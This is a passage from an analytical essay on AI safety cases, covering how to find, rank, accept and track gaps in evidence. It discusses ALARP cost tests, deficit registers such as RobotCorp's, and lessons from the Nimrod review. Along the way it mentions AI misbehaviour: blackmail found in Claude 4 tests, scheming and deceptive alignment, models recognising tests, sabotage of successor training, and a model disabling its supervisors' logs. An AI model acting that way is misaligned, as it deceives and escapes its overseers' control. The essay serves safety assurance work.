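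Buhl and colleagues call these gaps open research problems and say that solving them could make the argument compelling. Nobody could use the sketch to approve a model today, but a reader can see which claim each missing result would undermine. With Anthropic's report, METR had to work through the argument to find that much of the case depends on claim 3.

### Should the evidence start before training?

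*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises most alignment safety cases for starting too late. According to the paper, AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but tend to write a justification after the model is finished, arguing in effect that it is safe because nobody has found a problem. By contrast, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence.

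Their example addresses two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while concealing different goals. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It also marks the points that need a confidence argument and the parts that are still incomplete.

The blackmail case gives their criticism some support. Anthropic discovered the problem in tests it ran while already training the Claude 4 models, and Kutasov and colleagues later traced it mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of the safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools to act on its own. A reviewer of the training plan could have raised this gap as a defeater before training began. The criticism fits the debate sketch less well, because two of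 the sketch's four claims concern training and its continuation during deployment.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because AI developers often can't explain why a training method works. Engineers can explain why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, so a record of their decisions is evidence of safety. A complete record of decisions whose effects nobody understands would be much weaker evidence.

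Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept what remains as residual risk. But those percentages measure scheming only in tests. If the trained model is also better at recognising tests, the remaining risk in real use could be much higher than 1%. A developer can't make an informed decision to accept that risk without knowing its size.

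### Which gaps can more testing close?

It helps to sort these deficits by what would resolve them. If the doubt would disappear once the team had run its existing kinds of test as often, and in as many settings, as it liked, the gap needs more testing. If the doubt would remain, but someone can describe a measurement that would settle it, the gap needs a new method, even if no tool can make that measurement yet. If nobody can describe such a measurement, the gap needs a theory that nobody has.

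| What would close the gap | Examples |
|---|---|
| More testing | Evaluators have tested agents alone but not in teams; they have tried too few scenarios; they have tried a training method only on smaller models |
| A new method | The model recognises tests; reviewers miss cheating; the model doesn't write down its reasoning; nobody knows how much an audit misses |
| A theory | Nobody can predict which training will carry over to new situations, or show that success in debate implies honesty |

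The boundaries between these categories can move. Efroni's planted loopholes turned part of the problem of detecting cheating into a matter of running more tests. Developers may also put a gap in whichever category suits them, calling it theoretical to avoid paying for tests, or a testing problem so they can cite a large number of runs. They should have to state what measurement would settle each doubt, so that an outsider can check the category.

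Sorting these doubts matters because the easiest work may address only a small part of the total. Suppose a team's total doubt about a model's alignment is 10%. Two points come from having tried too few scenarios, three from the possibility that the model recognises tests, and five from not knowing how its training will generalise. Unlimited testing of the existing kind would reduce the total only to 8%. A new method that halved the doubt about test recognition would reduce it to 8.5%, almost as much.

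A simple ranking by benefit per unit of effort can also get the order wrong, because it ignores how one kind of work affects the value of another. If a team runs 100,000 tests and then finds that the model recognised most of them, it will have to repeat many of them. A more sensible order would be:

1. **Make the free decisions.** The team specifies what results would count against the claim. Before training starts, it also sets some tests aside and never trains on anything like them, since it can't restore a test afterwards.
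2. **Run a small number of varied tests, including tests of agents in teams.** Misbehaviour is bad news even if the model knows that it is being tested, so these runs can reveal a serious problem cheaply.
3. **Work on methods.** The team makes its tests harder to recognise and measures how many planted problems its audits miss.
4. **Run the large test campaign.** Good results now count for more, because the team has a better idea of what they would have revealed.

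Gaps in theory don't fit in this queue because nobody can estimate the effort needed to close them. Assuming a very large effort would put them last, even though they account for half the doubt in the example. The team should list them separately and support research on them if it can. In the meantime, it should use remedies that make a gap matter less without closing it, such as denying the model access to critical systems or having people check its most important work.

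## Does the cost test work when the harm could be catastrophic?

The test for leaving a deficit open compares the cost of closing it with the harm it might lead to. British engineers developed this kind of comparison for mines, factories and reactors, where five things are usually true:

1. People can estimate the risk.
2. There is an upper limit, above which the activity may not go ahead whatever its benefits.
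3. Good practice exists to compare with.
4. Money can buy more evidence or more safety.
5. Whoever accepts the risk is answerable for the harm.

None of these is fully true of frontier AI, and the lack of an upper limit causes the most trouble.

### Checking the five assumptions

The cost test works well for some AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies it to complex engineering models, including neural networks, and defines "model risk" as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs. An engineer can estimate that risk for a model that inspects pipes, because the cost of missing a crack is roughly known. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the risk of a general-purpose model escaping human control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*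 (2025) adds that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American limit of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold identifies when a model might be able to cause harm, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company says it will not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but doesn't define the phrase, and it has no criteria for accepting risks from misalignment.

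Good practice is still developing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes external review of its risk reports as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. Many developers compare their risk with a baseline, such as a rival's model or their own previous one. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, every comparison looks reassuring while the total risk keeps rising.

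More money can provide some evidence, such as more test runs, but not the missing theory of how alignment training carries over to new situations.

The last assumption, that somebody is accountable, holds only partly. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision and must publish their reasoning. But a company worth $1 trillion that causes $20 trillion of harm can lose at most a twentieth of that amount, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to hear the case.

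### What if nobody can buy the evidence?

The first problem with the test concerns gaps that no available measure would close. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A developer may leave a gap open if no reasonably practicable measure would close it.
2. For some gaps, no such measure exists at any price.
3. The developer may therefore leave those gaps open, however serious they are, unless the risk exceeds the upper limit.
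4. Nobody has agreed on an upper limit for frontier AI.
5. The test therefore never stops a deployment because of such a gap.

The first step is too generous to the developer. Closing the gap is only one of the four remedies. When the evidence to close it isn't available, the developer can often make the gap matter less by changing the design or restricting how people use the system.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would bring benefits of 500. There is a 2% chance that the model is misaligned, which would cause a loss of 10,000, so the expected harm is 200. No test can reduce the uncertainty about whether it is misaligned. A restricted release, without access to critical systems, would bring benefits of 400 and an expected harm of 40. The restriction reduces the benefits by 100 and the expected harm by 160, so the developer has to adopt it even on an ordinary cost-benefit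 comparison.

Cancelling the release altogether would give up the remaining 400 to prevent the remaining 40. The test would require this only if the disproportion factor were above 10. So the test can require a developer to restrict a model when no evidence is available, but it will rarely forbid a release with large expected benefits, which only an upper limit would do reliably.

Agreeing on a limit would not be enough to decide whether to release a model, because estimates of the risk are so uncertain. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe and honest estimates range from 0.1% to 10%. The developer can't release the model if it must prove that the risk is below the limit, but it can if a regulator must prove that the risk is above it. The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the limit. In *Edwards*, the burden fell on the mine owner because the owner created the risk and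 knew most about it, and both reasons apply to AI developers.

A safety margin is another way to allow for uncertainty. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one to cover problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that people get around. They report that developers' thresholds often omit this margin.

### What if almost any expense is proportionate?

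The second problem leads to the opposite result, in which the developer can never stop working on a gap:

1. A developer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.
2. The reduction in risk is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss.
3. If the loss is enormous, even a tiny fall in probability is worth a great deal.
4. Some measure that might lower the probability slightly is nearly always available.
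5. The developer therefore never reaches the point at which it may stop.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, preventing the deaths of all eight billion people is worth £16,000 trillion. Lowering the chance of that by one in a billion is worth £16 million, before applying any disproportion factor. But no one can tell whether a particular test lowers the chance by one in a billion, by a thousand times that, or not at all, so the calculation can't establish how much the test is worth.

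Feakins and colleagues recognise this difficulty, writing that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because whoever owns the risk may decide that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. But if the severity really were infinite, any reduction in probability would be worth an infinite amount, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. ALARP helps only if the loss is finite, or if people judge the risk to be insignificant without multiplying probability by severity. Judges and inspectors do make such judgements, but then the decision to stop rests on their sense of what is insignificant, and comparing costs adds little.

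A better reply is that safety measures can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose that delaying a model by a year would lead to a million deaths because treatments arrive later. Delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of eight billion deaths by more than 1 in 8,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the threshold is 1 in 80,000.

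This gives the developer a stopping point, so the fifth step above is too strong. But the stopping point depends on guesses about treatments that don't exist yet and about how much a year of safety work would achieve. It also counts only people alive today, and anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Amodei himself concludes that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up.

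Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty. They describe an alternative, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them. This avoids relying on a single probability, but people still have to decide which futures to include and what counts as acceptable. The method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

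### Why ranking still works

A team can decide which investigation to do next even if it can't work out when to stop. Suppose three investigations concern the same catastrophe, and finding and fixing the problems in each would lower the probability of that catastrophe by the invented amounts below.

| Investigation | Fall in probability (percentage points) | Effort | Fall per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
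| Make the tests harder for the model to recognise | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Repeat the tests with real tools and memory | 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Add more scenarios of the existing kind | 0.05 | 2 | 0.025 |

The expected benefit per unit of effort is the last column multiplied by the loss. Because the loss is the same in every row, it cancels when the team compares two rows. The first investigation has twice the expected benefit per unit of effort of the second, whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or eight billion. A disproportion factor also cancels. Repair costs do not cancel, but they hardly matter when the loss is enormous.

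Some errors in the probabilities cancel too. If the team has overestimated every fall in probability tenfold, the order stays the same. The team doesn't need figures for each row either. The first investigation takes a quarter of the effort of the second, so it ranks higher as long as it achieves more than a quarter as much.

The size of the loss matters again when deficits could lead to different harms. If one deficit could lead to a cyberattack costing $1 billion and another to millions of deaths, the team has to compare the two harms, at least roughly. Even a team that follows a perfect ranking can spend its whole budget and still have a model that is too dangerous to release.

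### Can anyone accept a risk they can't describe?

In both problems, people at least know what the harm would be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, describes a case in which they don't. The cyber-misuse argument relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack. If there is still doubt after investigation about whether the monitoring is fast enough, Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess the risk from that doubt before accepting it. That means estimating how severe and how likely an undetected attack would be. The attack is new by definition, so nobody can estimate either with confidence.

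Barrett and colleagues expect the same circular problem elsewhere in frontier AI. A developer that can't predict new dangers will turn to monitoring after release, then find that it can't be sure of detecting dangers it didn't predict. Their checklist of doubts includes "unknown unknowns", and the example response is a plan for adaptive monitoring, which leads back to the same problem.

They suggest relying more on resilience and arguing that it will be sufficient. They don't develop the idea, but it has a clear advantage. Resilience means limiting damage and recovering from it whatever the cause, so a developer can argue for it without predicting the cause. If a model runs in an isolated system whose total destruction would be a loss of 100, unknown failures can't cause a loss of more than 100 as long as the isolation holds. The developer can then rely on a limit it can test instead of a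 probability it can't estimate. For example, a drill can show whether staff can restore a system from backups within a day, even if nobody knows what might destroy it.

Nuclear power offers some support for this approach. Collman, Rogero and Brewer write in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that nuclear plants have such robust and redundant protections that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. But those protections depend on a deep understanding of how reactors work, and AI developers don't understand their own systems that well.

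Resilience also fails when the harm can't be reversed. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a thief has copied them. One threat in Anthropic's policy is sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the chance of a later catastrophe, such as an AI manipulating how its successors are trained. Backups would not help if nobody noticed the sabotage. A model that resists its overseers might also attack the means of recovery. So resilience can justify accepting unknown harms only when they are limited and slow enough to stop.

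### The dispute over high-assurance safety cases

A high-assurance safety case would show that the probability of a catastrophe is very low, perhaps well below 1%. People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether developers must have one before they proceed.

In an essay that appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series but gives only their own views, Collman and colleagues accuse AI developers of unreasonable confidence. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk was acceptable. They argue that, unlike bridge builders, who know roughly how bad a collapse could be, AI developers don't know the limits of the harm they might cause. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including risks that nobody has identified, and to halt when it exceeds the expected benefits.

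Collman and colleagues give the example of extreme persuasiveness, which an earlier version of Anthropic's policy left out because the company didn't yet understand it well enough. They point out that poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that the risk is small. This objection is sound and applies to any deficit that a developer omits because it is hard to describe. Their demand for numbers is less convincing, because an estimate of unidentified risks would be mostly a guess. Still, outsiders could object that a published guess of 5% is too high, which they can't do with a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The same standard applies to Collman and colleagues, who say that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence but offer no calculation in the essay.

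Some AI safety researchers agree that the danger is serious but doubt that companies will produce high-assurance cases in time. One reason is that the developer would have to protect a very capable model from theft by the most capable states. Another is that scheming is hard to rule out. Suppose the limit is a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and a scheming model would certainly cause one unless other safeguards stopped it. Even if unusually favourable evidence lowers the chance of scheming to 4%, those safeguards must cut the risk by a factor of eight, against a model that may be trying to defeat them.

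These researchers also doubt that a careful company should stop on its own if it can't make a safety case. Suppose the total risk is 4% while a careful developer leads and 6% if it withdraws and a careless rival takes over. Stopping would then make the world less safe. But if the careful developer's presence makes its rivals hurry, and that raises the 4% to 7%, the careful developer should stop. Nobody has reliable figures for this comparison, and every company has a reason to believe it is the careful one.

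Anthropic now uses similar reasoning. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that promise in its 2026 policy, arguing that if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any existing safeguards.

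The new policy limits this reasoning in two ways. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. And if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. These restraints are useful, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in the lead. A limit that bound every developer would remove the main excuse for proceeding. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Amodei has since proposed for legislation, which include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

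The York group defends proportionality in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), where "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They warn against "unnecessary exceptionalism" about AI and against unjustifiably sacrificing values such as fairness and autonomy for safety. They want each safety case to show who benefits and who bears the risk, and they rule out arrangements in which some people bear risk without benefiting.

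That rule is hard to satisfy for a global catastrophe, since it would reach people who have never used AI. Habli and colleagues generally emphasise context, but some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, concern them wherever a model is used. They say developers should ensure "with high confidence" that models don't show these abilities. This is in effect an upper limit, although they don't say how high the confidence must be. So even strong supporters of proportionality don't rely on it alone for the most dangerous abilities.

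### What can a developer do instead?

When the cost test gives no usable answer, a developer still has four options.

Narrowing the model's use by limiting users, tools and access is usually the best first step, because the developer can check these limits without knowing the model's goals.

A developer can be more confident in a safety claim if they weaken it, but weakening it doesn't make the model less dangerous. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the chance of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. Suppose a team is 60% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1% and 95% confident that it is below 5%. If the highest acceptable chance is 1%, the team is not confident enough in the first claim and the second is too weak, so neither justifies a release.

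One option is to redesign the system so that the safety case depends less on the AI component. Habli and colleagues describe a drone in which a monitor blocks sudden, extreme commands from such a component. This works well when software can detect a dangerous output, but a monitor that detects subtly false safety research is much harder to build.

Not deploying the model is the right choice if the risk remains above whatever limit applies, or if the harm would be irreversible and nobody can show that the risk is below the limit. But withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the danger if the developer keeps using it internally. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to be greatest inside AI companies in the near term. A decision not to deploy therefore has to cover internal use too.

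## How are deficits tracked, and does tracking help?

A decision to leave a deficit open depends on facts that may change. A gap in the insulin pump's testing may be harmless while trained patients use the pump at home, but serious once a hospital buys it. By then, the engineer who accepted the gap may have left the company. A deficit register, a maintained list of deficits, lets someone else find, understand and reopen that decision. For each deficit, the team records its status, importance and treatment, and what should prompt a review. Researchers have worked out in some detail what an entry should contain, but they have hardly begun to test whether keeping a register makes a system safer.

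### What should an entry contain?

For *Defeater Cards*, Usman Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers, including some on AI auditing and software design. They concluded that teams document defeaters inconsistently and often leave out their reasoning, so later reviewers can't tell why somebody raised or dismissed a doubt. They propose 16 criteria, in five groups, for a good record. The table applies them to the doubt about infinite loops in the pump's dose routine.

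| Group | Criteria | What to record | In the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 3 | How somebody found the doubt, what prompted it, and in which version | A reviewer noticed the loop while reading version 2 of the routine |
| People | 2 | Contributors' expertise and what each of them said | A software engineer raised it and a diabetes nurse judged the harm |
| Reasons and scope | 5 | Why it matters, on what assumptions, how severe and likely it is, and where it applies | Sensors drop out often enough for the loop to matter during background infusion |
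| Response | 4 | The fix and its limits, how far to trust it, the remaining risk, and what should prompt a review | A timer cuts off the motor; the team will look again if the sensor changes |
| Debate | 2 | Challenges, replies and changes of status | The first fix failed in review and the second passed |

The card is a form with a header for an identifier, keywords, the type of defeater, a version number, a date and a status. The sections below it cover what the doubt is, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it arises, and how the team has responded.

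For a deficit that a team leaves open, the most important items are its status, the remaining risk and the conditions for review. A status such as "open", "mitigated" or "residual" helps with sorting but can mislead. One of the paper's two worked cards concerns molecules that perform computations and might one day help deliver drugs. Its status is "mitigated", but the card also records that the fix doesn't deal with long-term storage and that timing errors may build up when circuits are linked. Anyone who searches the register only for open entries will miss these risks. An entry with a remaining risk should come up for review whatever its status.

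### A worked card for a drone

The other card records a doubt about the claim that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other hazards when it flies beyond its pilot's sight. The drone combines radio signals, radar and cameras, and the safety argument relies on three kinds of sensor being more reliable than one. But when the sensors disagree, the software may switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". This problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. According to the card, which is marked "open", some drones can't use this fix and a risk of missing another aircraft remains.

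The card is far more useful than a line such as "sensors may be unreliable", partly because it is specific enough for a reader to find its faults. The fix addresses only glare, but the description also lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects as causes. Evasive manoeuvres with delays of more than 1.5 seconds are counted as breaking a two-second limit, with no explanation of how the two figures fit together. The paper's text and the card also give different reference numbers for the claim under challenge, which is harder to excuse in a method meant to make doubts traceable.

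The conditions for review are also missing. One of the 16 criteria calls for them, but the form has no separate field for them. The researchers use the "event/trigger" field for the conditions that cause the failure, such as glare near the horizon. That helps a pilot decide when to be careful, but the safety team needs to know what should make them reconsider the entry, such as a new camera or a plan to fly in a different climate.

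The form also has no field for an owner, a review date or the cost of closing the gap. The "who" section lists the people who examined the doubt, but none of them has to act on it.

### The RobotCorp register

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, an August 2026 study led by Stephen Barrett, contains a detailed register for an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, wants the agent to write some of its product code. In its safety case, the company claims that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million.

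The register lists 18 defeaters:

| Part of the case | High | Moderate | Low | Structural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on the agent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The argument that the agent lacks the ability to scheme | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| The case as a whole | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The entries about controls are general questions about whether oversight is fast enough, whether safeguards could fail together and whether anyone has experience with a new kind of check. Most of the entries about ability repeat doubts about DeepMind's scheming argument, which RobotCorp borrowed.

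One defeater no longer applies because the team replaced the assumption it attacked. The other 17 are unresolved, but the register has six labels for this, such as "open, acknowledged" and "addressed, unresolved". This makes it hard to tell which doubts the team has investigated and which it has only noticed. The researchers point out that an unresolved defeater doesn't mean the case will fail.

Each entry has a status and a severity, but no cost, owner or review date. The severity column sometimes indicates the work required. For example, one gap can be closed by defining a term properly, while more evidence can't settle a doubt about how the agent will change employees' behaviour. But this isn't enough information for a cost test. The lack of costs is a particular problem because RobotCorp's managers are now deciding whether to pay for more controls and evidence, rather than whether to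 deploy the agent. The researchers acknowledge that they have not compared the costs with the benefits.

The register is also incomplete. An appendix deals with ten doubts about oversight, and some other defeaters appear only next to the claims they challenge. A manager who read only the register's 18 entries would miss several of these defeaters.

The study's separate list of things the decision-maker doesn't understand is a better idea. For each item, the decision-maker records how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. The person playing this role did not understand at all where the 1 in 10,000 target came from or what delaying deployment would cost, and the decision depended on both. In such cases, the decision-maker must resolve the problem, give good reasons for relying on somebody else's understanding, or not decide. This list makes it harder for a manager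 to approve a long register without understanding it.

### A model entry

The example below adds the missing fields. In it, a company uses an AI model to maintain its internal software and claims that the model can't switch off the logs its supervisors rely on. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier, version and date | EV-07, version 2, 12 October 2026 |
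| Claim affected | The model is unable to switch off the supervisors' logs |
| Deficit | Evaluators tested the model in single sessions, but in real use it keeps notes for 24 hours |
| What would settle it | Repeating the tests with the real tools and a full day's notes |
| Chance that the claim is false | 1%; two evaluators' estimates ranged from 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Loss if it is false | 1,000, allowing for the second log |
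| What else covers it | A second log that the model has no permission to change |
| Related entries | EV-03 and EV-11, which rely on the same test software |
| Cost of the tests | 40 |
| Treatment | The company deletes the notes every 24 hours |
| Remaining risk | An expected loss of 10 |
| Status | Accepted as a residual doubt |
| Owner | The head of evaluations |
| Who accepted it | The head of safety, who does not control the evaluation budget |
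| Reopen if | The company adopts a new model version, adds tools or permissions, or keeps notes for longer; an incident involves this model; the second log fails; or the estimate rises above 1.7% |
| Next review | 12 January 2027, even if none of these happens |

The 1.7% is the approximate chance of a false claim above which the cost test requires the company to run the new tests. Suppose the tests would catch 80% of false claims without raising false alarms, and a repair would cost 100. At a 1% chance, the tests prevent an expected harm of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 8. With a disproportion factor of 3, this counts as 24. Subtracting the expected repair cost of 0.8 leaves 23.2, which is less than the 40 that the tests cost, so the company may leave the gap open. If a new version of the model raised the chance to 3%, the tests would be worth up to 69.6 and the company would have to run them.

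That threshold can be calculated only because the entry includes a cost. Even if nobody trusts the 1% estimate, reviewers can ask whether anything they have learned could push it above the 1.7% threshold.

### What should happen when a trigger occurs?

A trigger is useless if the entry still counts as accepted until somebody reviews it. RobotCorp has a stricter rule. Its claim covers a particular model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may suggest code but may not merge it into the product until it has passed a new check. A slow review therefore keeps the company from using the agent fully, which gives it a reason to be quick. The equivalent in the model entry would be to turn off the model's notes until the head of safety has accepted the doubt again.

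Triggers can miss gradual changes. One member of the RobotCorp team worried that the agent might become more capable as it learned about the code and its reviewers, without anything triggering a new check. A fixed review date provides some protection against this.

Too many reviews would also make each one less careful. Suppose a register has 200 entries and each takes an hour to review. If every update to the model reopened every entry, weekly updates would occupy five people full time, and they would soon start approving entries without reading them. If each entry lists what it depends on, a change to the model's memory might reopen only the 30 entries that list memory. A new model version could still reopen most of the register, which is a good reason to include review time in the plan for that version.

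### Who looks after the gaps once people use the system?

Many safety engineers have treated a safety case as something to finish before approval. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that engineers shouldn't update an argument often, because having to change it once the system is in use implies that it was invalid from the start. That view discourages people from reopening an entry, since doing so would be an admission of failure. Denney and his colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center are working on cases that engineers update using measurements from operation.

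*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes marking each place where the designers' argument depends on how people use or maintain the system. Each mark, called an operational claim point, leads to a separate argument for the operators. Operational claim points resemble the assurance claim points that lead to confidence arguments, but much of the evidence for the operators' argument comes from daily use.

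In the insulin pump example, one mark is on the definition of "routine use" and another is on the list of hazards. Operators must show that real use stays close enough to the definition. Hospitals do this with written procedures and audits. Patients at home receive training and check-ups, every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every 12 months for established ones.

These intervals determine how long a false assumption can go unnoticed. If a patient is equally likely to start misusing the pump at any time, the next check-up is on average six weeks away with quarterly visits and six months away with yearly ones. Yearly visits may be reasonable if established patients rarely change their habits. But experienced patients seem more likely to alter their pumps, so a register entry about tampering might justify more frequent checks for some of them.

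Fenn and colleagues' other example is the emergency chute on an airliner, which deploys when somebody opens the door unless the crew has switched the door to manual. The designers can test the chute, but they rely on airlines to maintain it and on crews to set the doors correctly. The operational argument therefore cites servicing schedules, crew training, rehearsals and a check by a second person. The marks show both companies who is responsible for each assumption after the aircraft changes hands.

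AI developers and their customers need a similar handover. RobotCorp could not simply reuse DeepMind's safety case, because it assumed Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Barrett's team recommends that developers give customers a safety case for the model that states the conditions under which it holds. Customers would also need the relevant part of the developer's register, since a gap that is harmless inside Google may be serious in a robot factory.

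Some specialists doubt that safety cases suit daily operations. Fenn and colleagues cite research showing that operational managers rarely think in terms of risk and focus on following rules and keeping safety barriers working. Other researchers would replace the safety case during operations with a simpler diagram of barriers. Fenn and colleagues reply that operators would then lose sight of why each barrier matters, but they have not yet tested their own approach with designers and operators. A register can serve both groups if each entry gives operators a specific check to carry out and links that check to the claim it protects.

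### What must AI developers record?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

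The chapter requires developers to complete a full risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an existing one, and to track and report serious incidents. These requirements correspond to two of the triggers in the model entry, a new version and an incident. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the requirements went far beyond industry practice when the code appeared.

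METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the code into a company policy, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with the code. The draft has sections on the contents of each model's safety report, updating those reports, and assigning responsibility and resources. A company with a policy like this could use those sections to record a deficit's owner and review date.

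A deficit register lists what a developer's evaluations leave unknown. Incident reports can't replace it, even if the developer reports every incident on time, because they are written only after something has gone wrong.

### Does any of this make systems safer?

The Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case that listed its hazards, but listing them did not prevent the accident. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that BAE Systems, which did most of the work on the safety case, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", so at most 30% had been dealt with. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. According to the review, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

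A hazard is different from a deficit, but a hazard that still needs "further work" has a deficit attached. The list therefore showed, two years before the accident, that most of the work was unfinished, but the follow-up failed. People widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Giving each open hazard an owner and a deadline, and requiring that the customer see the full list, might have exposed the problem. These steps would not have been enough, because the review also found errors of fact and analysis throughout the work.

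Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. This suggests that a good safety case can save lives, but it is a judgement made in hindsight about one accident. The review also criticised many other British defence safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists some of their faults, including excessive length, obscure language and a failure to concentrate on major hazards. A register with hundreds of detailed cards could easily have the same faults.

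There is little evidence for these methods. Hawkins and colleagues based their 2011 claims for separate confidence arguments on "preliminary experience", which concerned clarity and size rather than accidents. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, published by NASA in 2017) examined the effectiveness of assurance cases more broadly, using published literature and interviews to identify seven claims that people make for the method. Two are directly relevant to registers, namely that assurance cases improve how people allocate responsibility and that they organise information better than conventional methods.

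Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, point out that the literature behind that study contains very little systematic testing, and that the seven claims are too broad to test easily. They describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as "poor", and published success stories from large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Their criticism is more credible because all three work at York, where researchers developed many of the methods, and Hawkins led the 2011 paper. They add that a safety case is very unlikely to have no effect, since it at least takes money from other safety work. The same is true of a register, since filling in its cards takes engineers' time away from work such as testing.

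The newer proposals have not filled this gap. Gohar's team wrote the example cards themselves and left user studies for later. In the 12-week RobotCorp trial, the four participants found that listing doubts led them to change the decision and the design, and that writing down what they didn't understand revealed gaps they had missed. This supports the plausible idea that a register could help by making people confront their doubts before they commit. But the company was fictional, the people who judged the method had also worked on it, and there was no comparison group.

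A modest experiment could improve on this. Researchers could plant gaps in a safety case, announce a change to the system and ask reviewers which gaps now matter. Half of the reviewers would have full cards and the other half a plain list. If the cards raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 70%, a study with about 90 independent answers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nine reviewers per group could provide that many by judging ten gaps each, but a real study would need more reviewers because one person's answers tend to be similar in quality. The experiment would test whether cards help people reopen the right decisions, which is the main reason for keeping a register, but not whether they prevent accidents.

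### How can people game a register?

Once managers or regulators judge a team by its register, the team has a reason to make the register look good. *Defeater Cards* warns of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out, misclassify or selectively include defeaters to make a case look robust. For example, a team can fill its register with minor doubts that are easy to resolve and leave out a serious one.

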